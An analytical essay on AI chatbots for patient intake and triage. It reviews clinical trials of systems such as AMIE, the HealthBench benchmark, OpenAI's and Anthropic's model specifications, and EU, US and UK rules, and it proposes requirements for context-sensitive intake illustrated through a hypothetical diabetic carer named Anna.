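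This trial shows that *a* depends partly on whether patients know how to use the system. That is encouraging, because adding a 30-second video is much easier for a clinic than replacing its software. The gain was larger for people aged 40 and over than for younger people (0.76 versus 0.38 points), but smaller in rural areas than in cities (0.53 versus 0.73).

The two groups rated their awareness of their health needs almost equally, at 3.79 and 3.72. People without the lessons didn't realise that they had understood less. Patients' impressions are therefore a poor measure of whether an intake conversation covered what it should have.

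The trial can't show whether the P&P Care chatbot is better than a doctor, because everyone used it. Li and colleagues wanted a usual-care group, but there were too few doctors, and many were reluctant to be recorded. Instead, the team compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded at clinics. The chatbot scored much higher, for example 4.13 against 2.86 for diagnosis. But the team didn't randomise patients between the two, and the clinic conversations were easy to recognise.

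They were recognisable partly because 6.5% of them contained informal talk between people who already knew each other. A scoring system that rewards clear and concise exchanges gives no credit for such talk, although a patient may well mention a husband's stroke during it. But P&P Care's developers trained it to ask about living conditions, habits and state of mind as well as symptoms, which is more than Anna's form did.

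### AMIE in a Boston clinic

A smaller but more detailed study tested Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, offered it to patients with an urgent but not emergency appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them attended the appointment. The study had no comparison group.

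AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, took each patient through five phases:

1. **Intake.** It introduces itself and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It chooses each question according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it lacks.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It tries to confirm or rule out its leading explanations, then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
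4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, worded as things to discuss with the doctor.
5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient wants to stop.

In the third phase, patients can see what the system has understood before a doctor reads it, which Anna never could. The second phase is less reassuring, because its questions are meant to help with diagnosis. AMIE might well have found out about Anna's nights, since poor sleep is an obvious cause of tiredness, but it would have had less reason to ask why she skips her insulin. The physicians who supervised the conversations praised AMIE for steering unfocused stories back to the key clinical details. It might have steered Anna away from her account of her husband's stroke, which could easily sound unfocused.

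Before the appointment, the clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary. Doctors who had treated the most participants said patients arrived with their thoughts organised. The doctors could check a history instead of collecting one, and spend more of the visit on counselling and shared decisions. Patients liked describing their specific problem instead of completing a checklist. These benefits, however, were reported in interviews with ten doctors and 20 patients who knew they were part of a Google study.

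### Diagnoses, plans and changed behaviour

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians reviewed the patients' records and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

The 90% figure may be slightly too high. The reviewers didn't see AMIE's output, but the records came from doctors who had often read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. For 52 patients, no test confirmed that diagnosis. If a doctor agreed with AMIE about one of these patients, AMIE would count as correct.

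Asking more questions didn't always improve AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The list usually improved with more answers in cases where the final version contained the right diagnosis, but further answers made little difference in the other cases. AMIE's confidence rose in both. Srirag and colleagues found something similar when they tested models on emergency triage.

Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan also compared AMIE's management plans with the doctors' own. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript. A patient's circumstances probably matter most to a plan's practicality, but it isn't clear from the ratings why the doctors did better. Neither patients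 nor doctors saw AMIE's full plans during the study.

Doctors returned 60 surveys about the appointments, and in 16 cases they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. They thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of the other 44 visits, which is about 25 visits, or a quarter of all those in the study. The survey didn't establish whether they had asked an extra question about the patient's life, chosen a different test or left a question out.

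This may still be consistent with the PreA trial, where the notes showed no detectable change. The AMIE doctors were reporting their own impressions, and much of what changes in a conversation is never recorded in the notes.

### How patients and physicians rated the chat

Brodeur and colleagues used better-established measures of patient-centredness than the PreA trial did. These included a patient questionnaire from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, and items from two scales for assessing clinical skills and patient-centred communication. Most patients rated AMIE favourably for politeness, listening and explaining. Physicians who read the transcripts rated it higher than patients did for empathy and for understanding patients' concerns, so developers who rely on expert ratings may judge the system too favourably.

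Fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. A patient with those doubts may be willing to describe a sore throat but not trouble at home.

All these ratings were of the chatbot. After the appointment, patients answered questions only about how efficient it had been and how they felt about AI, so the study did not measure whether they found their doctors more or less person-centred than usual.

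The Lancet has since published the study, which Schaekermann announced on Google's blog in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for any of the four reasons set in advance, such as a risk of harm. Versions differ on how many conversations the supervisor added to or corrected. The earlier preprint describes three, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six. Either number is small, but a clinic without live supervision would have nobody to make those corrections. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

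### Two patients with something else on their minds

Of the 114 patients who started a conversation with AMIE, two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their record. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

The open conversation revealed these patients' real reasons for the visit. If the intake had used a question tree that began from the recorded complaint, they would have answered questions about the wrong problem. The study doesn't explain why the records were wrong. The patients may not have wanted to tell whoever booked the appointment the real reason, or that person may have misunderstood them. Their doctors might also have discovered the reason during the visit, but would have had less time to prepare for it.

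Such mismatches may be common. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the physician described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. Some of those differences will have been reasonable, because a physician has to deal with the most dangerous problem first.

A single question can also bring out a hidden concern, without a full conversation. Sorin and Klang describe an experiment with 20 family doctors, some of whom asked patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss. These doctors left fewer concerns unaddressed than at their earlier visits, and the appointments did not take longer. A fixed form could include the same question.

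The AMIE study excluded people with pregnancy-related or mental health concerns, so the two patients could no longer take part once they revealed why they had really come. The study therefore doesn't show what AMIE would have done for them.

### Who was left out

The AMIE study excluded patients for practical reasons. Nobody had yet tested AMIE on psychiatric problems, the hospital's ethics board ruled out pregnant patients, and live supervision required patients to share their screen from a computer. But together, the exclusions removed many of the people for whom context matters most.

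The most serious omission is patients with mental health complaints. Emotional state is one of the ten domains of context in Weiner's coding system, and depression can lead someone to stop taking insulin. The PreA and P&P Care trials also excluded people with psychological disorders, so none of the three trials can show how well AI intake serves them. Pregnancy can change which treatments are safe and what a patient wants from the appointment, and a pregnant patient may not want to tell a chatbot about it.

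Patients also had to have English listed as their main language in the clinic's records. A chatbot might greatly help other patients by letting them describe their problem in their own language, or it might misunderstand them without anyone noticing. People whose only device was a phone could not take part, and they may be poorer or less used to computers than those who did. The PreA trial is more informative here, because its participants used phones and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan.

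Participants in Boston also had to have a single complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study, yet only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. Older patients tended to need longer conversations because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. It isn't clear which of Anna's problems a booking clerk would record as her single complaint.

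### A trial that could settle the question

Sorin and Klang propose that the primary outcome be the share of patients whose main symptom or concern is missing from the intake summary or wrongly described. Researchers would ask patients separately what they wanted to discuss, without showing the chatbot their answers. They would then compare those answers with the conversation and the summary to see whether the chatbot had failed to ask or the summary had left something out. Omissions from the summary could be common. In a test they cite, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes and left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases.

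Asking clinicians to rate the summaries wouldn't be enough. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations with a voice-based chatbot, clinicians tended to rate relevance lower when the patient had talked for longer (r = −0.39). Those patients may have rambled, but a clinician who doesn't know which details will matter could also give a low rating to a summary that included Anna's nights with her husband.

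An accurate summary still wouldn't show that the doctor used it. To find out, researchers would have to record the appointments and code them for contextual errors, as Weiner's group does. They could randomise patients to usual care, a short form with questions about difficulties at home, or a conversation with a chatbot. Comparing the last two groups would show whether conversation adds anything beyond the right fixed questions. The coders shouldn't know which group a patient was in.

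The usual coding method would need to change because it counts only the contextual factors that come up. Suppose each group contains 100 patients with one relevant factor each. In usual care, 50 factors come up and the doctors plan around 35 of them, or 70%. With the chatbot, 80 come up and the doctors plan around 48, or 60%. The chatbot looks worse, although 13 more patients have a plan that fits their lives. Across all 100 patients, M, the share whose factor is left out of the plan, falls from 65% to 52%. Researchers could interview every patient after the appointment about what makes their care difficult, and also count the factors that never came up. They should include people who gave up on the chatbot.

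Such a trial is feasible. If M is 40% in usual care, the trial would need about 355 patients with a contextual factor in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. It would need somewhat more because each doctor would see several of these patients, and total recruitment would have to be higher still because not every patient has such a factor. The PreA team enrolled about 700 patients per group in less than three months.

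## What a context-sensitive behaviour specification would need to require

If a developer wants an intake model to find out about Anna's nights, somebody has to write that requirement down. A behaviour specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. Developers use it to train and test the model, and other people can use it to hold the developer to account. An intake tool that runs on a large language model usually has two, a general one from the company that made the model and a set of instructions from the company that built the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their general specifications, but patients seldom see the instructions inside a clinic's tool.

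### General specifications from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI updated its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five underlying values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want.

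That guidance would help if Anna had already mentioned her husband. But it mainly concerns evidence the model has, and an intake model's harder task is to identify missing information. Anna clearly wants help to stop feeling exhausted, but the model lacks information about her life.

The Model Spec also ranks instructions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put its own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. So if a developer tells the model to ask 12 fixed questions and return one of three urgency levels, the model should normally do so, even with a patient who wants to talk about something else.

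In 2025 OpenAI justified giving developers this freedom by predicting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be true of a holiday-planning app, but patients don't choose their practice's intake software and may have to change doctors to avoid it. OpenAI also committed to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it. Mowshowitz reports that these commitments haven't changed either, so a patient could have a weaker guarantee in a clinic's tool than in ChatGPT.

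Still, the new Model Spec gives a model some room for judgement. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody fully anticipated, but warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. An intake model could respect both warnings by passing on Anna's remark about her insulin, which the 12 questions didn't anticipate, without deciding for her that she needs help at home. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, so the developer of an intake tool would have to write harder ones itself.

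In its constitution, the specification for its Claude models, Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons than on giving rules. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly "when followed too rigidly". It keeps absolute rules for a few very dangerous behaviours and leaves most of the rest to judgement. It also says Claude should refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business using it has instructed, and this provision matters directly for intake.

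Anthropic names medical advice as a subject on which it may give Claude more specific guidelines. It also has some specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution, so a clinic buying a specialised intake model can't assume that the constitution applies. The clinic also can't assume that a model follows its specification. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

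### What HealthBench rewards

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to measuring the behaviour that intake needs. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, doctors wrote criteria that add points for what a reply does well and deduct points for faults such as dangerous advice. The score is the share of the available points that a reply earns.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. In the theme called context seeking, important information is missing and a good reply asks for it. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) counts 594 of these conversations, or 11.9% of the total, so a model's overall score is roughly

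0.119 × context-seeking score + 0.881 × average score on the other themes.

A model that scored 70% on HealthBench's other themes and zero on context seeking would still get about 62% overall. Doubling a context-seeking score from 35% to 70% would add only four points to the overall score. OpenAI still reports HealthBench results for new models, including in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but a clinic choosing an intake model needs a separate context-seeking score.

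The most recent results by theme come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an October study of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews scored 35.2% on 495 context-seeking questions and 62.0% on 431 questions about emergency referrals. These scores measure only accuracy and completeness, not how often the overviews asked for missing information, but the 35.2% does suggest that answers tend to be poor when a question leaves out something important. A search summary also differs from an intake chatbot, which can wait for a reply.

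*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a short prompt that told models to identify missing information that could "materially change the answer", ask focused questions and never invent facts about the patient. All four models tested with it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a related test, and the gain remained after scores were adjusted for answer length. The prompt also told the models to check requests for mistaken assumptions, so the gain may not be due entirely to the questions.

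HealthBench's focus on clinical information is a limitation that matters more for Anna. *Linking Knowledge to Care* used an AI model to find 1,498 English HealthBench conversations in which the doctors' criteria called for more information. Only 312 of these came from the context-seeking theme, so asking questions matters well beyond it. But the paper looked for missing clinical information, such as a clearer account of symptoms, medical history or facts that would narrow down the diagnosis. A model could ask for all of this and still not learn that Anna's husband had a stroke.

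HealthBench scores also depend on the marker, usually another AI model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran HealthBench as one of 30 medical tests and found it among the hardest of the open-ended ones. The study replaced the usual marker, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. Two published scores may therefore differ partly because different models did the marking.

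### Legal rules on triage software

The EU's AI Act classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. In the original Act, the second group included medical devices.

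Anna's form handles routine requests to a general practice, so it may not count as emergency triage. It could still be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device. Even then, the duty of oversight has a gap, because a doctor who can overrule the "routine" label doesn't see on his screen the fact that would give him a reason to do so.

US law has a similar gap. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software isn't regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on them. Software that advises patients directly isn't exempt. Requiring independent review makes sense for a drug recommendation, because a doctor can compare the reasons with what she knows. But a doctor who reviewed the reasons for calling Anna's request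 routine would find them sound, because they follow from the answers Anna gave, and reviewing those answers won't reveal the question that was left out.

In the UK, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. NHS clinical safety standards require both the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to keep a log of possible hazards and how they control them. That log will certainly include a missed heart attack, but it will include a care plan that ignores the patient's life only if somebody thinks to add it. UK data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers could argue about whether labelling a patient "routine" is such a decision, and the right is of little use to patients who don't know that software made the decision.

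### Requirements for the conversation

None of these documents specifies how an intake model should find out about a patient's circumstances. The nine requirements in this and the next two parts are inferences from the research on intake, not existing rules, and no study described so far has tested them as a set.

An intake model should begin with an open question and keep the patient's own words. When the English system Tele-Doc made patients pick a condition first, some chose one they didn't have and typed their real problem into its questionnaire. Researchers could test this requirement with the comparison Sorin and Klang propose between patients' stated concerns and the intake summary. Patients' own words take longer to read, and if a triage doctor handles 300 requests in a day, an extra 20 seconds on each adds an hour and 40 minutes. Some patients also find an empty box harder to use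 than a list, so the model should offer an example of a useful answer.

The model should also ask about contextual red flags, such as missed appointments or diabetes that is no longer under control. Clinicians in the largest VA study asked about only 55% of them. A developer could write simulated patients who each have a red flag and reveal the reason for it only if the model asks. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a sensible way to mark the results. Before the test, examiners decide which questions are essential and which are useful. A model loses marks if it asks an essential question too late to affect the decision, but gets credit for asking even when the patient can't answer.

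Every question takes patients' time. English practices received 6.1 million clinical requests online in July 2026. A 20-second question on every request would have taken patients about 34,000 hours in total. If one in five requests had a red flag and only those patients had to answer, it would have taken about 6,800 hours. Finding red flags may also require access to the medical record, which some patients won't want to give.

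The specification should also cover how the model asks questions. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots that deal with patients, penalises a model that regularly asks several questions at once. It also penalises presumed feelings, such as saying "You must be so worried" when the patient hasn't mentioned worry. An intake model should ask Anna how her insulin has been going without telling her how hard her life must be.

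Finally, the model should list the important questions it did not ask. A symptom checker calculates as if an unasked question made no difference, and if a summary doesn't mention missed insulin, a reader can easily assume the patient takes it. A developer could test this by deleting one answer at a time from a finished conversation and checking that the summary lists it as unknown instead of "no". A list of 50 items would be useless, so it should contain only facts that could change the urgency level or the care plan, and somebody has to choose them.

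### Requirements for the urgency level

Fixed rules should apply to known emergencies, whatever else the patient has said. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline to a man with suicidal thoughts until researchers added normal blood tests to his case, whereas a fixed rule would have kept showing it. Developers can test each rule by surrounding the danger sign with reassuring but irrelevant details and checking that the software still responds every time. The drawback is over-triage, because a rule broad enough to catch nearly every heart attack will also send people with indigestion to hospital.

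Outside those emergencies, the model should be able to give a conditional answer or postpone its decision. The four-letter scale used to test ChatGPT Health did not allow the conditional plans that models often gave in free text. A good test would use cases in which one missing reading decides the urgency. The model should ask for the reading or explain what to do for each possible result, and real patients should then try to follow the advice. Postponing a decision is dangerous if nobody returns to it, so each open case needs a deadline, after which it goes to a member of staff at the more urgent of the possible levels.

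The model should also revise its triage level when later facts arrive. Six models that read triage conversations in stages did no better with the whole conversation than with its opening. A developer can repeat that test and also check whether the final level stays the same when the same facts are presented in a different order. Repeated changes may confuse clinicians, so the software should record which fact caused each one.

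Some facts should not change the urgency level. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models recommended urgent care more often when a case described the patient as Black or homeless, although the clinical facts were identical. To test for this, developers should change one such detail and compare the answers. If *n* pairs of cases all give matching answers, the true rate of unwanted changes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so 60 matching pairs can't exclude a rate of 5%. Developers should also shuffle the order of the urgency levels, because Warner and colleagues found that option order affected models' answers, especially in smaller models.

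Someone has to decide which facts belong on this list, and that will sometimes be difficult. Instructing the model to ignore housing altogether would replace one error with another, because a patient with nowhere to rest may need to be seen sooner.

### Requirements for reaching a clinician

A patient who asks for a person should get one, instead of having to hang up as some callers in South Yorkshire did. A practice could test its system with callers who ask in different words, accents and languages, and measure how many reach a member of staff and how long it takes. If many patients ask, the old telephone queue will return. The practice might then be tempted to make the option harder to find, so it should publish how many patients ask for a person and how many reach one.

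The last requirement is that the clinician sees the patient's history separately from the urgency label. Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a blood clot in the lungs when a triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure. Researchers could test this in the actor trial outlined earlier by randomising whether the doctor sees the label or the patient's account first. Whoever sorts the queue needs the label immediately, because nobody can read 300 histories to find the one urgent case. But the doctor who rings Anna could read her account first and open the label afterwards, although this will take longer than glancing at one word.

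### The same patient under two instructions

Suppose that an LLM conducts Anna's intake, and that its developer has given it this invented instruction:

> Ask the 12 questions in order. If the patient raises anything else, acknowledge it politely and repeat the question. Finish with one level: emergency, same day or routine.

Anna writes that she has been exhausted for a month and is up most nights with her husband. The model replies with sympathy and asks again whether she has lost weight. Afterwards, the doctor receives the same summary as in the original example. The model has followed its instruction exactly and, by the standards used to test the San Diego flowchart chatbot, has handled Anna's remark correctly.

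A context-sensitive instruction might look like this:

A context-sensitive specification would need to require the AI to ask what has been happening and what worries the patient most, and to check every item on the emergency list. If something at home may be affecting a long-term condition, the AI should ask how the patient is managing her treatment. It should give an urgency level or state which fact it needs first. It should send the clinician the patient's own words, followed by a list of important questions it did not ask, and put the urgency level on a separate page.

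After checking for warning signs, the model now asks how Anna has been managing her insulin with such broken nights. She replies that she has been leaving out the evening dose, because if her blood sugar dropped there would be nobody to help either of them. The model asks for a blood sugar reading, but her meter has run out of test strips. It therefore recommends a call from the practice the same day, and tells her to seek emergency help without waiting for that call if she starts vomiting or becomes drowsy or confused. The first page of the summary reads:

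The patient said, "I'm up with him three or four times a night. I've been leaving out the evening insulin, because if I went low there'd be nobody to help either of us." The patient reported no chest pain, breathlessness, vomiting or confusion. Today's blood sugar is unknown. The patient was not asked about mood, other medicines or whether anyone could stay overnight.

A doctor who reads that is unlikely to increase the evening dose without talking to her.

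An invented model follows its instructions by assumption. To find out whether a real model would, a developer could compare two conversations that are word-for-word the same except for one fact. Anna has been skipping her evening insulin in one and takes it every night in the other. Under the invented figures used earlier for a symptom checker, the missed insulin raises her risk of dangerously high blood sugar from about 3% to 14%, which crosses the 10% threshold for same-day care.

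Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the developer should run each version many times. If the model recommends same-day care in 17 of 20 runs when the missed insulin is included and in four of 20 when it is left out, the difference is 65 percentage points. With so few runs, the true difference could be between about 40 and 90 points. A model under the rigid instruction would probably show no difference, because it discards the fact.

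A second pair could keep the missed insulin but make Anna's husband well enough to call for help. Her urgency level should stay at "same day", since a risk of 14% is above the threshold either way, but the summary should change because the doctor now has more options for her evening dose. A developer who scored only the urgency level would miss that difference. A third pair could change Anna's ethnicity, which should not affect the level or the questions.

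In these tests the fact is already in the conversation, so they measure whether the model uses it. In a separate test, the simulated patient should mention her insulin only if the model asks. Neither kind of test can show whether a real patient like Anna would admit to skipping doses. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to how people behave, so the developer would eventually need to test the tool with real patients.

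### The case for rules and the case for judgement

A clinic has good reasons to prefer the rigid instruction. Its staff can read the 12 questions and know what every patient will be asked, and an investigator can trace an accident to a particular rule. The context-sensitive instruction contains phrases such as "may be affecting", which two models, or the same model before and after an update, could interpret differently. The clinic would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the developer changed the model.

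Rules also protect patients who are bad at pleading their case. In a system that responds to circumstances, an articulate person can describe theirs more persuasively, and patients at English practices have already learnt which phrases get attention. Judgement also leaves more room for prejudice, as the tests with Black and homeless patients suggest.

A clear rule can reduce arguments about blame, but it won't necessarily protect the clinic. If the questions leave out something any competent nurse would have asked, the written rule is evidence of the omission. Rules also save time, at least at intake. Twelve questions take a predictable few minutes, whereas Anna's account of her husband's stroke could take half an hour.

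The argument for judgement is that nobody can write all the rules. Even the Chicago questionnaire may have had no entry for Anna's reason. Adding one would help her but lengthen the list for everyone else, and the next patient would have a different reason. Asking everyone the same questions doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a form with no question about caring for a relative serves carers worse than other patients.

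An LLM can respond to a reason that isn't on any list, but the triage tests give little assurance that current models do so reliably. A clinic that replaced its rules with a model's judgement today would give up a known benefit for an uncertain one.

### Where a mixed design draws the line

A clinic can use both fixed rules and judgement. Fixed rules suit decisions where the danger is well known, delay is harmful and the right response is the same for almost everyone, as with crushing chest pain. Judgement is better for decisions that depend on the patient's circumstances, such as which follow-up question to ask, what to include in the summary and whether a routine request needs an earlier call.

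When the two disagree about urgency, the simplest arrangement is to take the higher level:

final level = the more urgent of (level from the rules, level from the model).

The model can raise Anna from "routine" to "same day" because of her insulin, but it can't downgrade an emergency, even if a neighbour thought the symptoms weren't serious. Only a clinician can lower the level.

This arrangement misses an emergency only if both the rules and the model miss it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rules miss 10% of emergencies and the model misses 20%. Together they would miss 2% if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss up to 10% if they tend to overlook the same patients. A false alarm needs only one of them to be wrong. Suppose the rules wrongly raise 5% of non-urgent cases and the model wrongly raises 10%. Unrelated mistakes would then send 14.5% of those patients to a higher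 level than they need. Any clinic that adopts the arrangement will miss fewer emergencies but book more unnecessary appointments, which delay other patients if the practice is already full.

Different people should control different parts of the design. Clinicians who answer for patients' safety should write the emergency list and approve every change to it. The developer can write the instructions for the conversation, but should publish them so that clinicians and patients can object. Patients and carers should help choose the questions about home life, since they know which ones feel intrusive and which are a relief to be asked. The clinic has to decide how many false alarms it can handle, because that depends on its staff.

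The patient should have a guaranteed right to reach a person. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instruction normally outranks a user's request, so a model told never to transfer a call would probably try to keep the patient talking. A practice should put the transfer outside the model's control, for example with a telephone key or a button that always works, rather than rely on the model to resist such an instruction.

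### Problems outside the model's control

A model that met all nine requirements would still depend on the clinic around it. It could mark Anna's request "same day" when the practice had already filled its last appointment at ten past eight. It could recommend the GP who knows her, but the practice's routing policy might send her to whoever was free. No instruction to the model could make a practice tell patients about the list of numbers that skip its AI receptionist.

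The appointment may be too short. In ten minutes, a doctor has to read Anna's account, ask about her blood sugar, agree a different insulin schedule and find out what help her husband is getting. Better intake gives the doctor more to cover. Even with prompts, clinicians in the Chicago trial left 42% of the known contextual factors out of their plans. A practice could give longer appointments to patients whose intake reveals a problem at home, but it would then have to see fewer people or employ more staff.

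Anna needs practical help as well as medical care. A carer who sat with her husband two nights a week might do more for her diabetes than any change of insulin. The intake model can record that she has nobody to help, and the doctor can refer her to the local council. Whether a carer comes depends on the council's budget and waiting list.
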